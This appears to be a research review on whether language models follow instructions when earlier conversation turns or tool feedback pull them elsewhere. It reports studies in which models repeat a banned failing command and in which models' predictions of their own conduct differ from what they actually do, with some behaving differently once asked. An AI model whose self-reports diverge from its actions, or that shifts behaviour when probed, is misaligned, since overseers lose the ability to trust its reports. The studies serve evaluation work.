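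The warning raised Gemma-3 12B's rate of following the instruction from 14 to 54 percent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose only from 7 to 11 percent. Five models improved, while Llama 3.3 fell from 100 to 52 percent. The researchers attribute that fall to noise from having only 15 trials per conversation length, but it seems too large for that, since the figures average over many lengths. The mean improvement of 8 percentage points was not statistically significant. The warning also reminded the models to follow the instruction, so the improvements don't prove that the models discounted the forced answers.

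Small models may repeat even an obvious failure. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies agents that use software tools by writing commands. In the worst case, a model wrote the same failing command six times, and when the researchers banned that command, the model wrote it again with extra fragments attached. Across all the tasks, replacing the failed command with a more abstract description reduced the repetition, while an added instruction didn't. This suggests that the models were copying the command, since the error message had already shown that it didn't work.

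A better test would use the person's own behaviour. In the courier example, researchers could give a model the dispatcher's instruction and a log of three walks round the lawn, with either a note that the worker chose that route or a note that the worker took a wrong turn. To check that the note wasn't just reminding the model of the instruction, they could also reverse the example, with a log of the worker crossing the lawn three times and a note that the worker had been trying to go round it. A system that copies the log would cross the lawn, and so would one that follows the instruction regardless. Only a system that takes account of what the worker was trying to do would have a reason to go round.

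Asking a model what it will do is a poor substitute for such tests. In the fixed-phrase conversations, Camassa and Shiller found that models predicted they would follow the instruction 14 percent of the time but did so 27 percent of the time. Asking the question also changed some models' behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction in 41 percent of trials without the question and 14 percent with it, while GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10 to 33 percent.

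Models could also point out the conflict and ask about it, but they seldom do. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave 14 models pairs of conflicting instructions. Among the replies that followed one of the two, at most 2.9 percent mentioned the conflict or hedged. When both instructions were in the same message, models followed the first between 72 and 95 percent of the time. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that a prompt could make models acknowledge conflicts and ask for clarification, but they then also asked when there was no conflict.
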